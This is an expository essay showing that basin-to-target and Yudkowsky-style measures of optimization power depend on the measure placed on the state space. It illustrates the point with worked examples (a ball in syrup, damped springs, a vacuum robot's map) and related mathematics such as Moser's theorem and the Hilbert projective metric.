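# How volume-based measures of optimization depend on the measure placed on the state space

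## Measuring optimization by the sizes of a basin and a target

In mathematics and computer science, to optimize a function means to find the input that gives its lowest or highest value. People also use the word more loosely for physical processes that bring things into a particular kind of arrangement, as when builders turn timber into the house on a blueprint or a seedling turns soil and air into a tree. Several writers on artificial intelligence and the theory of agents have tried to say what such processes share, and some have tried to measure their strength. On one common proposal, an optimizing process takes a large set of possible starting states into a small set of end states, and the more the set shrinks, the stronger the process.

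Calling a basin large or a target small requires a rule that assigns sizes to regions. Counting positions cannot distinguish a wide region from a narrow one on a slope, because any stretch of the slope, however short, contains infinitely many positions where a ball could be. Different rules can give the same process different strengths, so unless the process itself somehow determines the rule, its strength depends partly on the choice made by whoever describes it.

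### States, basins and targets

A ball creeps down one side of a valley filled with thick syrup. The syrup keeps the example simple by making the ball's speed depend only on its position, so a single number x, the distance from the lowest point, describes the ball's condition completely. In air, the ball would carry momentum, and a full description would also need its velocity. A system's *state space* is the set of all configurations it can be in under a given description. Here it runs from x = 0 at the bottom to x = 1 at the rim.

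A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given start. Suppose the ball's speed is proportional to its distance from the bottom. With time in suitable units, a ball that starts at x₀ is at x₀e^(−t) after time t. It gets ever closer to the bottom but never reaches it, so we count it as having arrived once it is within some tolerance, say 0.01. A ball that starts at the rim takes ln 100, or about 4.6, units of time to get that close, and it stays that close afterwards. A *target set*, T, is a set of states towards which the system evolves and in which it then stays, so the interval from 0 to 0.01 can serve as one. The *basin*, B, is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set. In this valley, the basin is the whole interval from 0 to 1, including the target.

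A *measure* assigns each region of the state space a non-negative size, and the size of separate regions combined is the sum of their sizes. Examples include length on a line, volume in a room, the number of items in a finite list, and probability, which has a total of one. Measured by length, the ball's basin has size 1 and its target has size 0.01.

### Flint's definition and a score to go with it

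Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency when something disturbs it on the way. The definition treats the system as a whole and does not separate an optimizer from the thing it works on. In one of his examples, builders work on a house in a sealed chamber that also contains their food, power, timber and blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew replaces it the next day. The target is the set of configurations with a finished house, and it has to be "small relative to the basin of attraction".

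Flint does not say how to measure the sizes of the basin and the target. He offers three ways to compare optimizing systems: robustness (how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands, and how large), duality (how well the part that optimizes can be distinguished from the part it acts on) and retargetability (whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target). None of them assigns a size to either set.

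Some of Flint's verdicts do depend on sizes, though. He asks whether the universe as a whole is an optimizing system, since it drifts towards maximum entropy, or greatest disorder. He answers that it is at most an extremely weak one, because a configuration picked at random would almost certainly be a near-uniform gas already, which means that the target fills almost the whole basin. Picking "at random" assumes a measure, which he does not name. Under a measure that puts all but a thousandth of the total weight on configurations with stars and galaxies, the same universe, on the same course, would shrink its possibilities a thousandfold. Nobody would seriously propose that measure, but the definition gives no reason to reject it. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which applies Flint's ideas to a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, restates the definition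 with the same two adjectives, "small" for the target set and "broad" for the basin.

The obvious way to make the condition numerical is a ratio. With μ for the measure,

basin-to-target score = log₂( μ(B) / μ(T) ).

This formula, which is not Flint's own, turns his verbal condition into a number. The logarithm to base 2 gives the result in bits, so each halving of the set adds one bit. For the ball, the ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100 and the score is log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits. Changing the units does not affect the score, since it multiplies both sizes by the same factor. The score does depend on the tolerance. A target from 0 to 0.001 gives 9.97 bits, and a target that consists of the lowest point alone, which has no length, gives an infinite score. This dependence is acceptable as long as one states the target, because coming within a hundredth and coming within a thousandth are different achievements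 and there is no reason to score them the same.

The formula has no term for disturbances. A reviewer in the discussion under *The ground of optimization* explains that it does not need one, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin does not change the system's tendency. The clause about perturbations therefore adds nothing to the definition. The formula accounts for robustness through the size of the basin. Flint compares a ball alone in its valley with a ball whose valley also holds a robot with the goal of getting it to the bottom. He ranks the system with the robot higher because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

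The score can reproduce that ranking. Suppose a barrier either stands across the slope at x = 0.5 or is absent, each case has half the weight, and the robot's own state is left out. The target still has size 0.01. Without the robot, a ball that starts above the barrier stays there, so the basin shrinks to 0.75 and the score is 6.23 bits. With the robot, the basin is 1 and the score is 6.64 bits, so the robot adds about 0.41 bits. If the case with the barrier has only a hundredth of the weight, the robot adds 0.007 bits, even though the robot, the ball and the valley are unchanged.

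### Yudkowsky's score

Twelve years before Flint's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, defined optimization power in a way that explicitly requires a measure on the state space. He starts from how improbable a result is. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any of the ways to arrange them make a car. To quantify this, one puts a measure on the state space, or counts the states if they are discrete. One then divides the total size of the states that rank at least as high as the actual outcome in the process's preference ordering by the size of the whole space. The power of the process in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. Twenty bits correspond to hitting a target that occupies about one millionth of the space.

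A second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), says the calculation requires a preference ordering and a measure, and also interprets the measure as the probabilities of outcomes without optimization. Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to carry out the calculation exactly for real-world problems. He means it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. But even if no one can compute it exactly, an ideal quantity must have a definite value, and this one has none without a settled measure.

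His score and the basin-to-target score differ in the denominator. Extend the ball's state space so that it runs from 0 to 4, with the valley still between 0 and 1 and the ground beyond the rim sloping away in the other direction. Let the preference ordering rank places by their closeness to the bottom, and let the outcome be a ball at 0.01. The states at least as good make up a hundredth of a unit out of four, so Yudkowsky's score is log₂ 400, about 8.64 bits, while the basin-to-target score is still 6.64. Whenever the target set consists of exactly the states that are at least as good as the outcome, and X is the whole state space, the two scores obey

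Yudkowsky's score = basin-to-target score + log₂( μ(X) / μ(B) ).

The basin-to-target score and Yudkowsky's score respond to different changes. If someone digs the valley out until its rim lies at 2, balls reach the bottom from twice as many places, and the basin-to-target score rises by one bit. Yudkowsky's score does not change, because the outcome is just as improbable as before. If someone instead extends X to run from 0 to 400, so that it includes more of the surrounding land, Yudkowsky's score rises to 15.29 bits even though the valley and the ball are the same. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a similar complaint, that the number seemed to reflect the size of the problem space more than anything else. Dividing by the basin avoids this particular complaint, because places from which the ball never reaches the bottom no longer count.

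It does not address the measure, which both scores need. The research group Dovetail, which studies optimization and agents, makes this dependence explicit in its terminology, where a change of state can be expressed in bits if the state space has a probability measure over it. The source of that measure is a separate question.

### How two measures can disagree

Even counting involves a choice, as Flint's first example shows. A short program computes the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly moving its current estimate x downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the program still reaches the right answer. In the idealized case of infinitely small steps, every positive estimate ends at √2, and every negative one ends at −√2, where the curve has its other minimum.

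The standard 64-bit floating-point format can represent almost 2⁶³ positive numbers. If the target is the one closest to √2, counting gives a score of about 63 bits. Measuring by length gives an infinite score for any finite tolerance, because the positive half of the number line is infinitely long. Counting is also biased, because the numbers become sparser as they grow: the format contains as many between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. Engineers chose that spacing to keep relative rounding errors small, and it is unrelated to how strongly the program homes in on √2.

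The word for this kind of unevenness is *density*: the factor by which one measure weights each point relative to another measure. Relative to length, the density of the stored numbers halves, on average, at each power of two. In general, if a measure ν has density ρ relative to μ, then the size of a region A under ν is the integral of ρ over A,

ν(A) = ∫_A ρ dμ,

and the two scores are related by

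score under ν = score under μ + log₂( average of ρ over B / average of ρ over T ),

with both averages taken by μ. A density that is the same everywhere cancels, which is why units do not matter. Any other density may shift the score.

Suppose each point between 0 and 0.01 gets eight times the weight of a point elsewhere on the slope. The target then has size 0.08 and the basin 1.07, and the ball's score drops from 6.64 bits to 3.74. Changing the target's weight can give the score any positive value. So if every density is allowed, the score shows only that the basin is larger than the target.

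### Four tests for a measure

The choice of measure therefore needs some restriction. For the strength of optimization to count as a property of the system, a measure would have to pass the four tests below, which are not Flint's or Yudkowsky's.

1. The coordinate test: the score is the same in all coordinates. One can give the ball's place by its distance along the slope or by its height above the bottom. The ball rolls in the same way whichever one uses.
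2. The merging test: the score is consistent when states are merged. Someone who records only which centimetre of the slope the ball is in should get the same score as someone who records its exact place, provided that no centimetre straddles the edge of the basin or of the target. (Readers of Flint's essay also raised the opposite worry, that idle extra dimensions can swell a basin at will.)
3. The no-choice test: the system fixes the measure without an observer's choice. Two people who know everything about how the system moves should have nothing left to disagree about.
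4. The plain-case test: simple, uncontroversial cases such as the ball in the valley get a score that is positive and finite.

Of the tests, the no-choice test is the one a reader might most reasonably reject. Velocity is relative to a frame of reference and is still a useful quantity, and one could treat bits of optimization the same way by always quoting the measure along with the number. This position is coherent, but two such numbers are comparable only if their measures are comparable. A claim that one system optimizes more strongly than another would therefore need an argument for the measures as well as for the numbers.

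The plain-case test requires only that the ball's score not be zero. This rules out a useless measure that gives every basin the same size as its target, which would score every system at zero, whatever the coordinates. Counting the ball has precedent in Flint, who treats it as a weak optimizing system. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) separates optimization from agency and counts balls that roll into basins as optimization. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* accepts that most attempts at a definition will include any system that starts in the basin of an attractor. It calls these cases "boring optimization", since most people are interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive. The test is compatible with that view because it allows the ball's nonzero score to be as small as one likes.

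## Changing the coordinates of a continuous state space

Under the coordinate test, the ball in the syrup should get the same score whether one records its distance x along the slope or its height above the bottom. In thick syrup, the ball's speed is proportional to the force along the slope, and so to the steepness. Its speed is also proportional to x, so the steepness is proportional to x and the height to x².

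If the rim has height 1, the basin runs from 0 to 1 in both distance and height. The target ends at a distance of 0.01, where the height is 0.0001. For the same motion of the ball, measuring regions by their length along the slope gives 6.64 bits, while measuring them by their extent in height gives log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29 bits.

### Powers of a coordinate

Squaring is one case of a wider family, y = x^k, where k can be any positive number. The basin still runs from 0 to 1 and the target now runs from 0 to 0.01^k, so

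score by length in y = log₂( 1 / 0.01^k ) = k · log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 k.

The score is 3.32 bits when k = 1/2 and 13.29 bits when k = 2. Every positive score corresponds to some k. For example, a k of about 0.15 gives 1 bit, and a k of about 15 gives 100 bits.

Length in y has density k·x^(k−1) relative to length in x. For k = 2, this density is 2x, which is small near the bottom. It averages 0.01 over the target and 1 over the basin, so switching from length in x to length in y shrinks the target relative to the basin by 99% and raises the score by log₂ 100.

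Both coordinates in such a pair can be natural ones. When friction slows a weight oscillating on a spring, physicists use both the amplitude of the motion and the remaining energy to describe how far it has decayed. The energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so each determines the other. If the amplitude falls to a hundredth of its maximum, the score is 6.64 bits by amplitude and 13.29 bits by energy.

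The ball's law of motion is equally simple in all of these coordinates, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one. The ball's distance after time t is x₀e^(−t), so y = x^k follows y₀e^(−kt). Each coordinate therefore approaches zero at a rate proportional to its current value. Only the constant k differs, and rescaling time would remove it.

The same factor affects a third way to score optimization. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, by the pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod, defines the "work" done as the difference in bits between the set of states at least as good as the starting state and the set at least as good as the final one. For a ball that creeps from 0.5 to 0.01, the work is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, by distance and 11.29 bits by height. DragonGod accepts this kind of dependence, holding that no measure of optimization is intrinsic to the process and that one has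 to specify the states, a probability measure and the objective functions before calculating anything.

### Carrying the old measure over

Recording heights instead of distances does not by itself change any score. Suppose someone switches to heights but gives each range of heights the length of the stretch of slope it came from. This is the *carried-over measure*, which mathematicians call the pushforward. The target's heights, from 0 to 0.0001, come from a stretch of length 0.01, so the target keeps the size 0.01 and the score stays at 6.64 bits. Relative to length in y = x², the carried-over measure has density 1/(2√y), which integrates to 0.01 over the target's heights.

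As in the valley example, carrying the measure over through any one-to-one change of coordinates leaves the size of every basin and target unchanged. The score therefore depends on the measure, and the choice of coordinates affects it only when someone uses volume in those coordinates as the measure. People can easily do this without noticing, because "uniform" and "at random" seem fully specified even when no coordinates are named. Bertrand's paradox, in which three ways to draw a "random" chord of a circle give three different probabilities for the same event, arises for the same reason.

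This makes the coordinate test easier to pass than it looked. A rule that uses length in whichever coordinates we happen to choose fails the test. Length along the slope passes if we convert it whenever we change coordinates, but so does vertical extent. The results of these two measures for the ball still differ by a factor of two, and the coordinate test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Any score from a suitable density

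The power maps produce every positive score for one particular target. A free choice of density does so for nearly any system. Let T have size a and let the rest of the basin have size b, with both sizes positive and finite. Pick any number r between 0 and 1. Give every point of T the density r/a and every other point of the basin the density (1 − r)/b. Under the new measure ν,

ν(T) = a · (r/a) = r and ν(B) = r + b · (1 − r)/b = 1.

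The target now makes up a fraction r of its basin, and the score is log₂(1/r). For the ball, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. A density of 50 on the target and about 0.505 elsewhere gives a score of one bit, while a density of about 0.000095 on the target and 1.01 elsewhere gives twenty bits.

The proof doesn't depend on how the system moves, so suitable densities could give Flint's builders in their sealed chamber a score of one bit and the ball a score of a hundred, or the reverse. Only scores of zero and infinity require a density that vanishes somewhere. The score is infinite if the whole target has zero weight, and zero if everything outside the target does.

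Smooth densities can also reach every positive score, so the contrived-looking jump at the edge of the target T is not essential. If we add a smooth bump of extra weight to the old measure inside T, the target's share of the basin rises continuously towards 1 as the bump grows. A growing bump elsewhere in the basin lowers the share continuously towards 0. Together, the two bumps produce every share between 0 and 1, and so every positive score, as long as there is room for a bump in both places.

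### Moser's theorem

In one dimension, choosing a positive density is equivalent to choosing a coordinate. If y(x) is the total weight between 0 and x, then the length of any interval measured in y equals its weight.

In higher dimensions this is less obvious, because several coordinates have to change together to produce one density. Moser (1965), in *On the volume elements on a manifold*, proved that suitable coordinates exist there too. His theorem covers smooth, connected spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge, such as the surface of a sphere or a ring. If two smooth densities on such a space are positive everywhere and have the same total, then some smooth one-to-one map of the space onto itself, with a smooth inverse, carries one density into the other. As *Geometry on surfaces, a source for mathematical developments* (2024) puts it, only the total volume matters. Even the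 total doesn't affect the score, because a constant factor cancels.

The proof is easiest to picture with a fluid. Spread the fluid with density ρ₀, and let the density change at a steady rate until it equals ρ₁, so that at time t between 0 and 1 it is

ρ_t = (1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁.

Because the total amount of fluid never changes, some current j can account for the whole change in density. It satisfies div j = ρ₀ − ρ₁, where div j is the rate at which the current flows out of each point. The fluid at each point then moves with velocity j/ρ_t, which is always defined because ρ_t is never zero. The map from each point's position at time 0 to its position at time 1 carries ρ₀ into ρ₁. If ρ₁ is ordinary volume and ρ₀ is the desired density, the end positions are the new coordinates, and ordinary volume in those coordinates is the desired measure.

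Basins usually have boundaries, and Dacorogna and Moser later proved a version of the theorem for bounded regions with a smooth boundary, in which the map keeps every boundary point fixed. *Moser's Method and Conservative Extensions of Diffeomorphisms* (2020) recounts this result. Relabelling the points inside a basin can therefore produce any positive score without changing the basin's boundary or total area. If each of several quantities ranges between two limits, the state space is a box, and *Moser’s theorem on manifolds with corners* (2016) covers that case. The map may then have to slide points along the faces of the box, because it can keep the whole boundary fixed only if the two densities already agree wherever faces meet.

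A corollary in *PointClouds* (2016) also matters to anyone who wants to fall back on "ordinary" volume. Any n-dimensional space of the kind Moser considered, with any smooth positive density, fits into 2n-dimensional flat space so that the density becomes its ordinary volume. For instance, an uneven weighting of a sphere is the ordinary area of some differently shaped surface in four dimensions.

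The equivalence can fail when densities are not smooth or have zeros. According to *Moser's Method and Conservative Extensions of Diffeomorphisms*, the version of the theorem for bounded regions is false for densities that are merely continuous. The density 2x is zero at the bottom of the valley, where the square root, the inverse of squaring, is infinitely steep, so squaring is not a change of coordinates in Moser's sense. *Morse-Bott Volume Forms* (2025) extends the theorem to densities that fall to zero in a regular way, like the square of the distance from a point in a plane. Two such densities with the same zeros and the same total are equivalent if the set of zeros has at least two dimensions fewer than the space. Neither is equivalent to ordinary volume, because no smooth map with a smooth inverse can turn a density with zeros into one without them.

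These limits are little help to someone who wants a fixed score. The coordinate y = (x + x²)/2 and its inverse are both smooth on the whole slope, and the density of y relative to length in x, (1 + 2x)/2, stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The ball still scores 7.63 bits in this coordinate, about one bit more than by distance.

### Rankings can reverse

A change of measure can alter comparisons between systems, because it does not always raise or lower every score together. For example, suppose two springs can each start with any amplitude from 0 to 1. Friction damps the first until its amplitude is below 0.1. The second has a motor that adds energy to weak swings and brakes strong ones, so its amplitude settles between 0.9 and 0.95. Both have the basin [0, 1]. The motor might never get going from an amplitude of exactly 0, but that single point has no length, so it does not affect the basin's size.

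| Measure | Damped spring, target [0, 0.1] | Driven spring, target [0.9, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|
| Length in x (amplitude) | 3.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Length in (x + x²)/2 | 4.18 bits | 3.81 bits |
| Length in x² (energy) | 6.64 bits | 3.43 bits |

The driven spring is the stronger optimizer by one bit when measured by amplitude, because its target is half as long. The damped spring is stronger by more than three bits when measured by energy, because its target covers only 1% of the energy range, while the driven spring's target covers 9.25%. The mild coordinate in the middle row also reverses the ranking, although its density never varies by more than a factor of three, so the reversal does not depend on the zero in the density 2x.

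The choice of measure can likewise determine which of two targets is larger whenever they share a basin and each has a region of positive size outside the other. Putting enough weight on the region that belongs to only one target makes that target the larger. In such cases, the claim that one system optimizes more strongly than another is no more objective than the scores themselves.

### How far two measures can disagree

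Two measures that weight points in nearly the same way cannot give very different scores. Suppose ν has density ρ relative to μ, and ρ lies between m > 0 and M everywhere. The scores differ by the logarithm of ρ's average over the basin divided by its average over the target. Both averages lie between m and M, so the scores differ by at most log₂(M/m) bits. This limit is one bit when M/m is 2 and about ten bits when it is 1,000. For the mild coordinate, M/m is 3 and the limit is 1.58 bits, while the ball's score actually changed by 0.99 bits.

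The quantity log(M/m) has a name in mathematics. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, study it as a distance between measures, the Hilbert projective metric. They give two equivalent formulas for it. One is the log of the highest density over the lowest, apart from exceptions of size zero. The other is the largest value, over all pairs of regions A and C, of

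log( ν(C)μ(A) / (μ(C)ν(A)) ).

This is how much the ratio of C to A differs between the two measures, apart from the base of the logarithm. Because the two formulas are equal, no smaller bound can hold for every pair of regions.

Cohen and Fausti's regions can lie anywhere, but a basin contains its target, which makes the bound slightly tighter. If the target takes up a fraction p of the basin under μ, the score can rise by at most log₂(p + (1 − p)M/m). With p = 0.01 and M/m = 3, this is 1.575 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for log₂(M/m). The difference shrinks with the target, so the tighter bound is practically no improvement for small targets.

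For two targets in the same basin, the basin's size cancels, and the difference between their scores can shift by at most log₂(M/m), so any larger lead survives the change of coordinate. In the table, the driven spring's lead of one bit under length in x became a deficit of 0.37 bits in the mild coordinate, a shift of 1.37 bits, within the limit of 1.58. If the basins also differ, the two scores can each shift by up to log₂(M/m) in opposite directions, so a lead is sure to survive only if it exceeds twice that limit.

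The Hilbert metric also obeys the triangle inequality. If two measures are each within one bit of a third, they are within two bits of each other, so people with similar weightings can agree on rough scores without agreeing on a measure.

All this requires M to be finite and m to be above zero. When the density reaches zero or grows without limit, Cohen and Fausti's distance is infinite and no bound holds. This happens with amplitude and energy, and with every power map except k = 1. For those power maps, the disagreement about the ball keeps growing as the tolerance around the bottom shrinks. The bound also does not determine which measures to admit. Requiring reasonable measures to stay within a factor of two of each other limits the disagreement to one bit, but length along the slope and extent in height do not meet that requirement, and someone would have to decide which of the two is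 unreasonable.

### Points, lines and unbounded basins

Many natural targets are single points, which have zero length. Flint describes both the square-root program and the ball in a steep valley as having a single target configuration, and *The ground of optimization* identifies the fixed points of dynamical systems theory with target sets that have one element. If size is measured by length, every such system with a basin of positive size scores infinity, so the scores can't rank them. Changing coordinates doesn't help, because a one-to-one map sends a point to a point, and neither does using a density relative to length, because its integral over a point is zero. A measure that puts positive weight on the point itself can give a finite score. For example, if half the basin's weight is exactly at the bottom of the valley, the ball scores one bit. But the amount of weight to put there is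 as arbitrary as the choice of density.

A commenter on Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* objected that it treats an event of probability zero as infinitely surprising, even though drawing a real number at random between 0 and 1 always produces such an event. The commenter allowed that physical quantities probably have finite precision, but thought a solid framework should work without that assumption. The objection is weaker against the basin-to-target score, because random draws land in different places while the ball approaches the same point wherever it starts. Assuming finite precision would still leave a measure to choose, because it replaces the point with a small cell, and someone has to set the spacing of the cells.

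A basin can also have zero area. On a mountain pass filled with the same syrup, only balls that start exactly on the ridge line creep to the ridge's lowest point, and all others slide off to one side. The basin is the ridge line and the target is a point on it, so both have zero area and the score is undefined. Using length along the ridge instead would give a number, but the measure of area on the mountain does not determine the measure of length.

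Unbounded basins cause the opposite problem. The square-root program reaches √2 from any positive estimate, and DragonGod has used such a program to argue that "smaller" makes little sense for infinite sets. The points of any interval around √2 can be paired one to one with the positive numbers, so by cardinality the target is as large as the basin, even though the program plainly optimizes. By length, however, the basin is infinitely larger. DragonGod proposes replacing both notions of size with probability. MacDermott and Oldenziel likewise note in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that one cannot count the outcomes in an infinite space and needs a measure to integrate over.

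Using probability makes the score finite, but its value depends on how widely the probability is spread. Suppose the target is all numbers within 0.01 of √2, and the starting estimate follows an exponential distribution with density e^(−x/c)/c and mean c. The program scores 7.68 bits with c = 1, 12.31 with c = 100, and 25.58 with c = 1,000,000. A change of coordinates can have the same effect. The coordinate u = x/(1 + x) maps the positive numbers to the interval from 0 to 1, and measuring length in u gives a score of 8.19 bits.

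This u describes the half-line by a bounded interval. Coordinate changes that map the half-line onto itself have slightly less freedom. *Diffeomorphisms and volume-preserving embeddings of noncompact manifolds* (Greene and Shiohama, 1979) extends Moser's theorem to unbounded spaces. It shows that a smooth coordinate change can turn one density into another exactly when the two have the same total and are either both finite or both infinite near each end of the space. Length in x and length in ln x both have infinite totals on the positive numbers, but only length in ln x is infinite near zero, so no smooth coordinate change of the half-line turns one into the other. Densities with a finite total can still give any positive score.

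A commenter on Altair's 2012 post *mathematical measures of optimization power* pointed out that specialists in optimization rarely compare the sizes of the target and the search space, partly because the search space is often unbounded. Instead, they compare the number of trials, the time, the resources and the quality of the solution.

Sometimes the target is unbounded as well. Flint also gives the example of a person who works to make money, and remarks that a high bank balance has no upper limit. If any balance above a million dollars counts as success, the basin and the target both have infinite length in dollars, so their ratio is undefined. If both are cut off at a very large balance and the cut-off is then raised, the ratio tends to 1 and the score to zero, which would imply that getting rich from any starting balance is no achievement. A probability distribution over balances avoids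 this result, and the score then depends on how probable a balance above a million dollars is under that distribution.

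## Merging, splitting and adding states

Counting the states in a finite list avoids the problems of stretched coordinates and infinite lengths, but it still involves a choice of measure, because someone has to decide what counts as one state. That decision can change the score as much as stretching the coordinates of a continuous space can.

### Counting squares on a map

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging area from anywhere in a room and parks there. Its map divides the floor into 100 squares, and 10 of them make up the charging area. If the robot's state is the square it is in, the basin contains 100 states and the target contains 10. Counting states gives a score of log₂(100/10), or 3.32 bits.

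A software update then splits each of the 90 squares outside the charging area into ten, to show the furniture in more detail. The basin now contains 910 states, and the score is 6.51 bits. The app on the owner's phone lists the ten squares of the charging area and merges the other 90 into a single entry, "away". With that list, the basin has 11 states and the score is 0.14 bits, even though the robot drives home by the same route in every case.

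| Description of the floor | States in the basin | States in the target | Score by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 100 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Each outside square split into ten | 910 | 10 | 6.51 bits |
| Each charging square split into ten | 190 | 100 | 0.93 bits |
| Outside squares merged into one | 11 | 10 | 0.14 bits |

If we split each target square into s states and every other square into r states, the score becomes log₂(1 + 9r/s). We can choose r and s to bring the score arbitrarily close to any positive number, so splitting squares gives practically the same freedom as choosing a density on a continuous space. Splitting every square into the same number of states leaves the score unchanged, as a change of units would.

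The bound from the continuous case also applies here. If no square splits into more than ten, the score can change by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The software update changed it by 3.19 bits, close to that limit.

Even in chess, which seems to have a ready-made list of states, the same arrangement of pieces can count as one state or several. The rules also depend on whose turn it is, which castling moves remain and how often the position has already occurred, so anyone counting positions has to decide whether to include these.

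### Variables that the system resets

A reader of Flint's essay pointed out in a comment that one can raise the score without touching the original states. Add n binary variables that affect nothing else, and let the dynamics set them all to zero after every step. Each of the robot's 100 squares now combines with 2ⁿ settings of the new variables, so the basin has 100 · 2ⁿ states. All the new variables end at zero, so the target still has 10 states, and

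score = log₂( 100 · 2ⁿ / 10 ) = 3.32 + n.

With twenty such variables, the vacuum cleaner scores 23.32 bits. The commenter concluded that this trick can make any such system look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

The trick depends on resetting the new variables. If they keep their starting values, the target also grows by a factor of 2ⁿ and the score stays at 3.32 bits. *The ground of optimization* notes that some systems move towards their targets along some dimensions but not others. This result is convenient for such systems, because an independent dimension along which nothing converges cancels out of the ratio.

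Flint's robustness has the same weakness as the score. It depends partly on the number of dimensions along which a system withstands disturbances. The dynamics undo any disturbance to a reset variable at the next step, so each added reset variable increases the system's robustness.

One reply is to define the target as all states in which the robot is in the charging area, whatever the values of the other variables. This set contains 10 · 2ⁿ states. The system reaches it and stays in it, so it qualifies as a target, and the score is still 3.32 bits. The extra n bits appear only if the target also requires those variables to be zero, and a different target may well have a different score. This reply works for a vacuum cleaner, whose owner cares only about where it parks. For a system with no owner or designer, such as Flint's growing tree, nobody has specified which variables belong to the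 target.

This reply does not work for the commenter's second example, in which a program repeatedly sets a single variable to zero. The program scores 8 bits if the variable has 8 bits of memory, and 64 if it has 64. The zero is the whole target, so nothing can be left out of its description. The commenter felt that this score does not match the task's difficulty, and suggested taking into account how many other optimizing systems share the target. That would require a way to count optimizing systems, which raises the original question again for a larger set.

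Probabilities handle these examples better than counts do. Suppose each added variable independently starts at zero with probability q. Then each one adds log₂(1/q) bits. Counting amounts to setting q = 1/2, which gives one bit per variable. With q = 0.99, each adds only 0.014 bits, and an idle variable that always starts at zero adds nothing. Memory that fills up with arbitrary data still adds bits. However, the list of states does not specify q, so it has to be obtained separately.

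### Choosing the simplest description

The commenter's main remedy was to apply Occam's razor and use the simplest description of the system. This removes the idle variables, because a description without them predicts the robot's movements equally well.

It is hard to know when to stop merging states. If the description only has to predict that the robot ends up in the charging area, two states are enough, "home" and "away". The same two states suffice for any optimizing system, so every system would score log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Keeping more states requires specifying what else the description should predict, such as the robot's route or how long it takes. That choice determines which states are kept, and therefore the score. The razor also gives no way to choose between equally simple descriptions, such as those based on the ball's distance and its height in the valley.

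The commenter also doubted the remedy, and expected the result to depend on the observer's prior assumptions. The hope was that observers who model systems differently would at least agree within a constant factor, as they do about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Changing the programming language alters every such length by at most a fixed number of bits. The commenter thought a guarantee like this might be impossible for optimization. Even if one exists, it would be of little use for the vacuum cleaner unless the constant is well below 3.32 bits.

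### Letting merged cells keep their weight

The app's "away" entry stands for 90 squares but counts as one. Giving a merged cell the total weight of its members corrects this. "Away" then has weight 90, and the app's list gives (90 + 10)/10 = 10, or 3.32 bits, as the original map did. This is the carried-over measure again, except that several old states now share one new state.

The correction works for any weights, equal or not. Let μ be the measure on the original states, and give each merged cell C the weight ν(C) = μ(C), the total weight of the original states in it. Suppose the basin consists of whole cells C₁, …, C_k. The cells do not overlap, so

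ν(B) = ν(C₁) + … + ν(C_k) = μ(C₁) + … + μ(C_k) = μ(B).

If the target also consists of whole cells, then ν(T) = μ(T) by the same argument. The ratio, and therefore the score, stays the same. Merging the states in several stages gives the same result as merging them all at once.

Any measure passes the merging test under this rule. If the ball's slope is one metre long and someone records the ball's position rounded down to a whole centimetre, length still gives 6.64 bits and vertical extent still gives 13.29. Like the coordinate test, the merging test gives no reason to prefer either measure.

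The proof fails when a cell lies only partly inside the target. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's map merges its 100 squares into 25 blocks of four, and the charging area covers two whole blocks and half of a third. The true target has weight 10, which gives a score of 3.32 bits. Leaving out the third block gives a weight of 8 and a score of 3.64 bits, while including all of it gives a weight of 12 and a score of 3.06 bits. The true score lies between these two, but the block map alone is not enough to calculate it. Only the larger version of the target is sure to contain the vacuum cleaner's final position.

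The error can be much bigger for small targets. If the charging area is a single square, the true score is 6.64 bits. On the block map, the score is 4.64 bits if the target is treated as one whole block, and infinite if it is treated as empty. Cells that straddle the edge of the basin cause a similar problem, because the robot gets home from some starting points in them but not from others.

The rule also doesn't determine how to divide a cell's weight when someone splits the cell. It only fixes the weight of a merged cell. If the target shrinks from the charging area to the charger's metal contacts, which lie inside one square, their share of that square's weight could be anything from zero to one. The score could then be any number from 6.64 bits upwards.

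So the inheritance rule still requires someone to choose weights for the states in the finest description, and equal weights are an assumption there too. DragonGod argues in *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* that the usual description of a larger basin and a smaller target tacitly assumes a uniform probability distribution. On this view, even in a finite space, a move into a smaller but more probable set is not optimization, since it was likely to happen anyway. A target inside its basin can't be more probable than the basin, but it can be nearly as probable. If the ten charging squares have 99% of the probability because the robot is nearly always parked, the score is only 0.014 bits.

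There may also be no finest description to use. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, points out that the space of positions and momenta has a natural smallest cell in quantum mechanics but not in classical mechanics.

### Macroscopic variables in thermodynamics

The choice of states raises a similar problem in thermodynamics. In Boltzmann's formula, the entropy of a gas is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the volume of the set of microscopic states compatible with the measured quantities. A microscopic state specifies the position and momentum of every particle. The difference between two entropies is k times the logarithm of a ratio of volumes, so it has the same form as the basin-to-target score.

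Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, argued that a physical object has no single entropy. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, whose electrical and mechanical properties are linked. An experimenter might work with the crystal's temperature, pressure and volume in one set of experiments, and with its temperature, one component of its strain and one component of its electric polarization in another. Each set gives a different entropy, which is a function of the variables used. In Jaynes's view, asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless until one has said which variables define its state.

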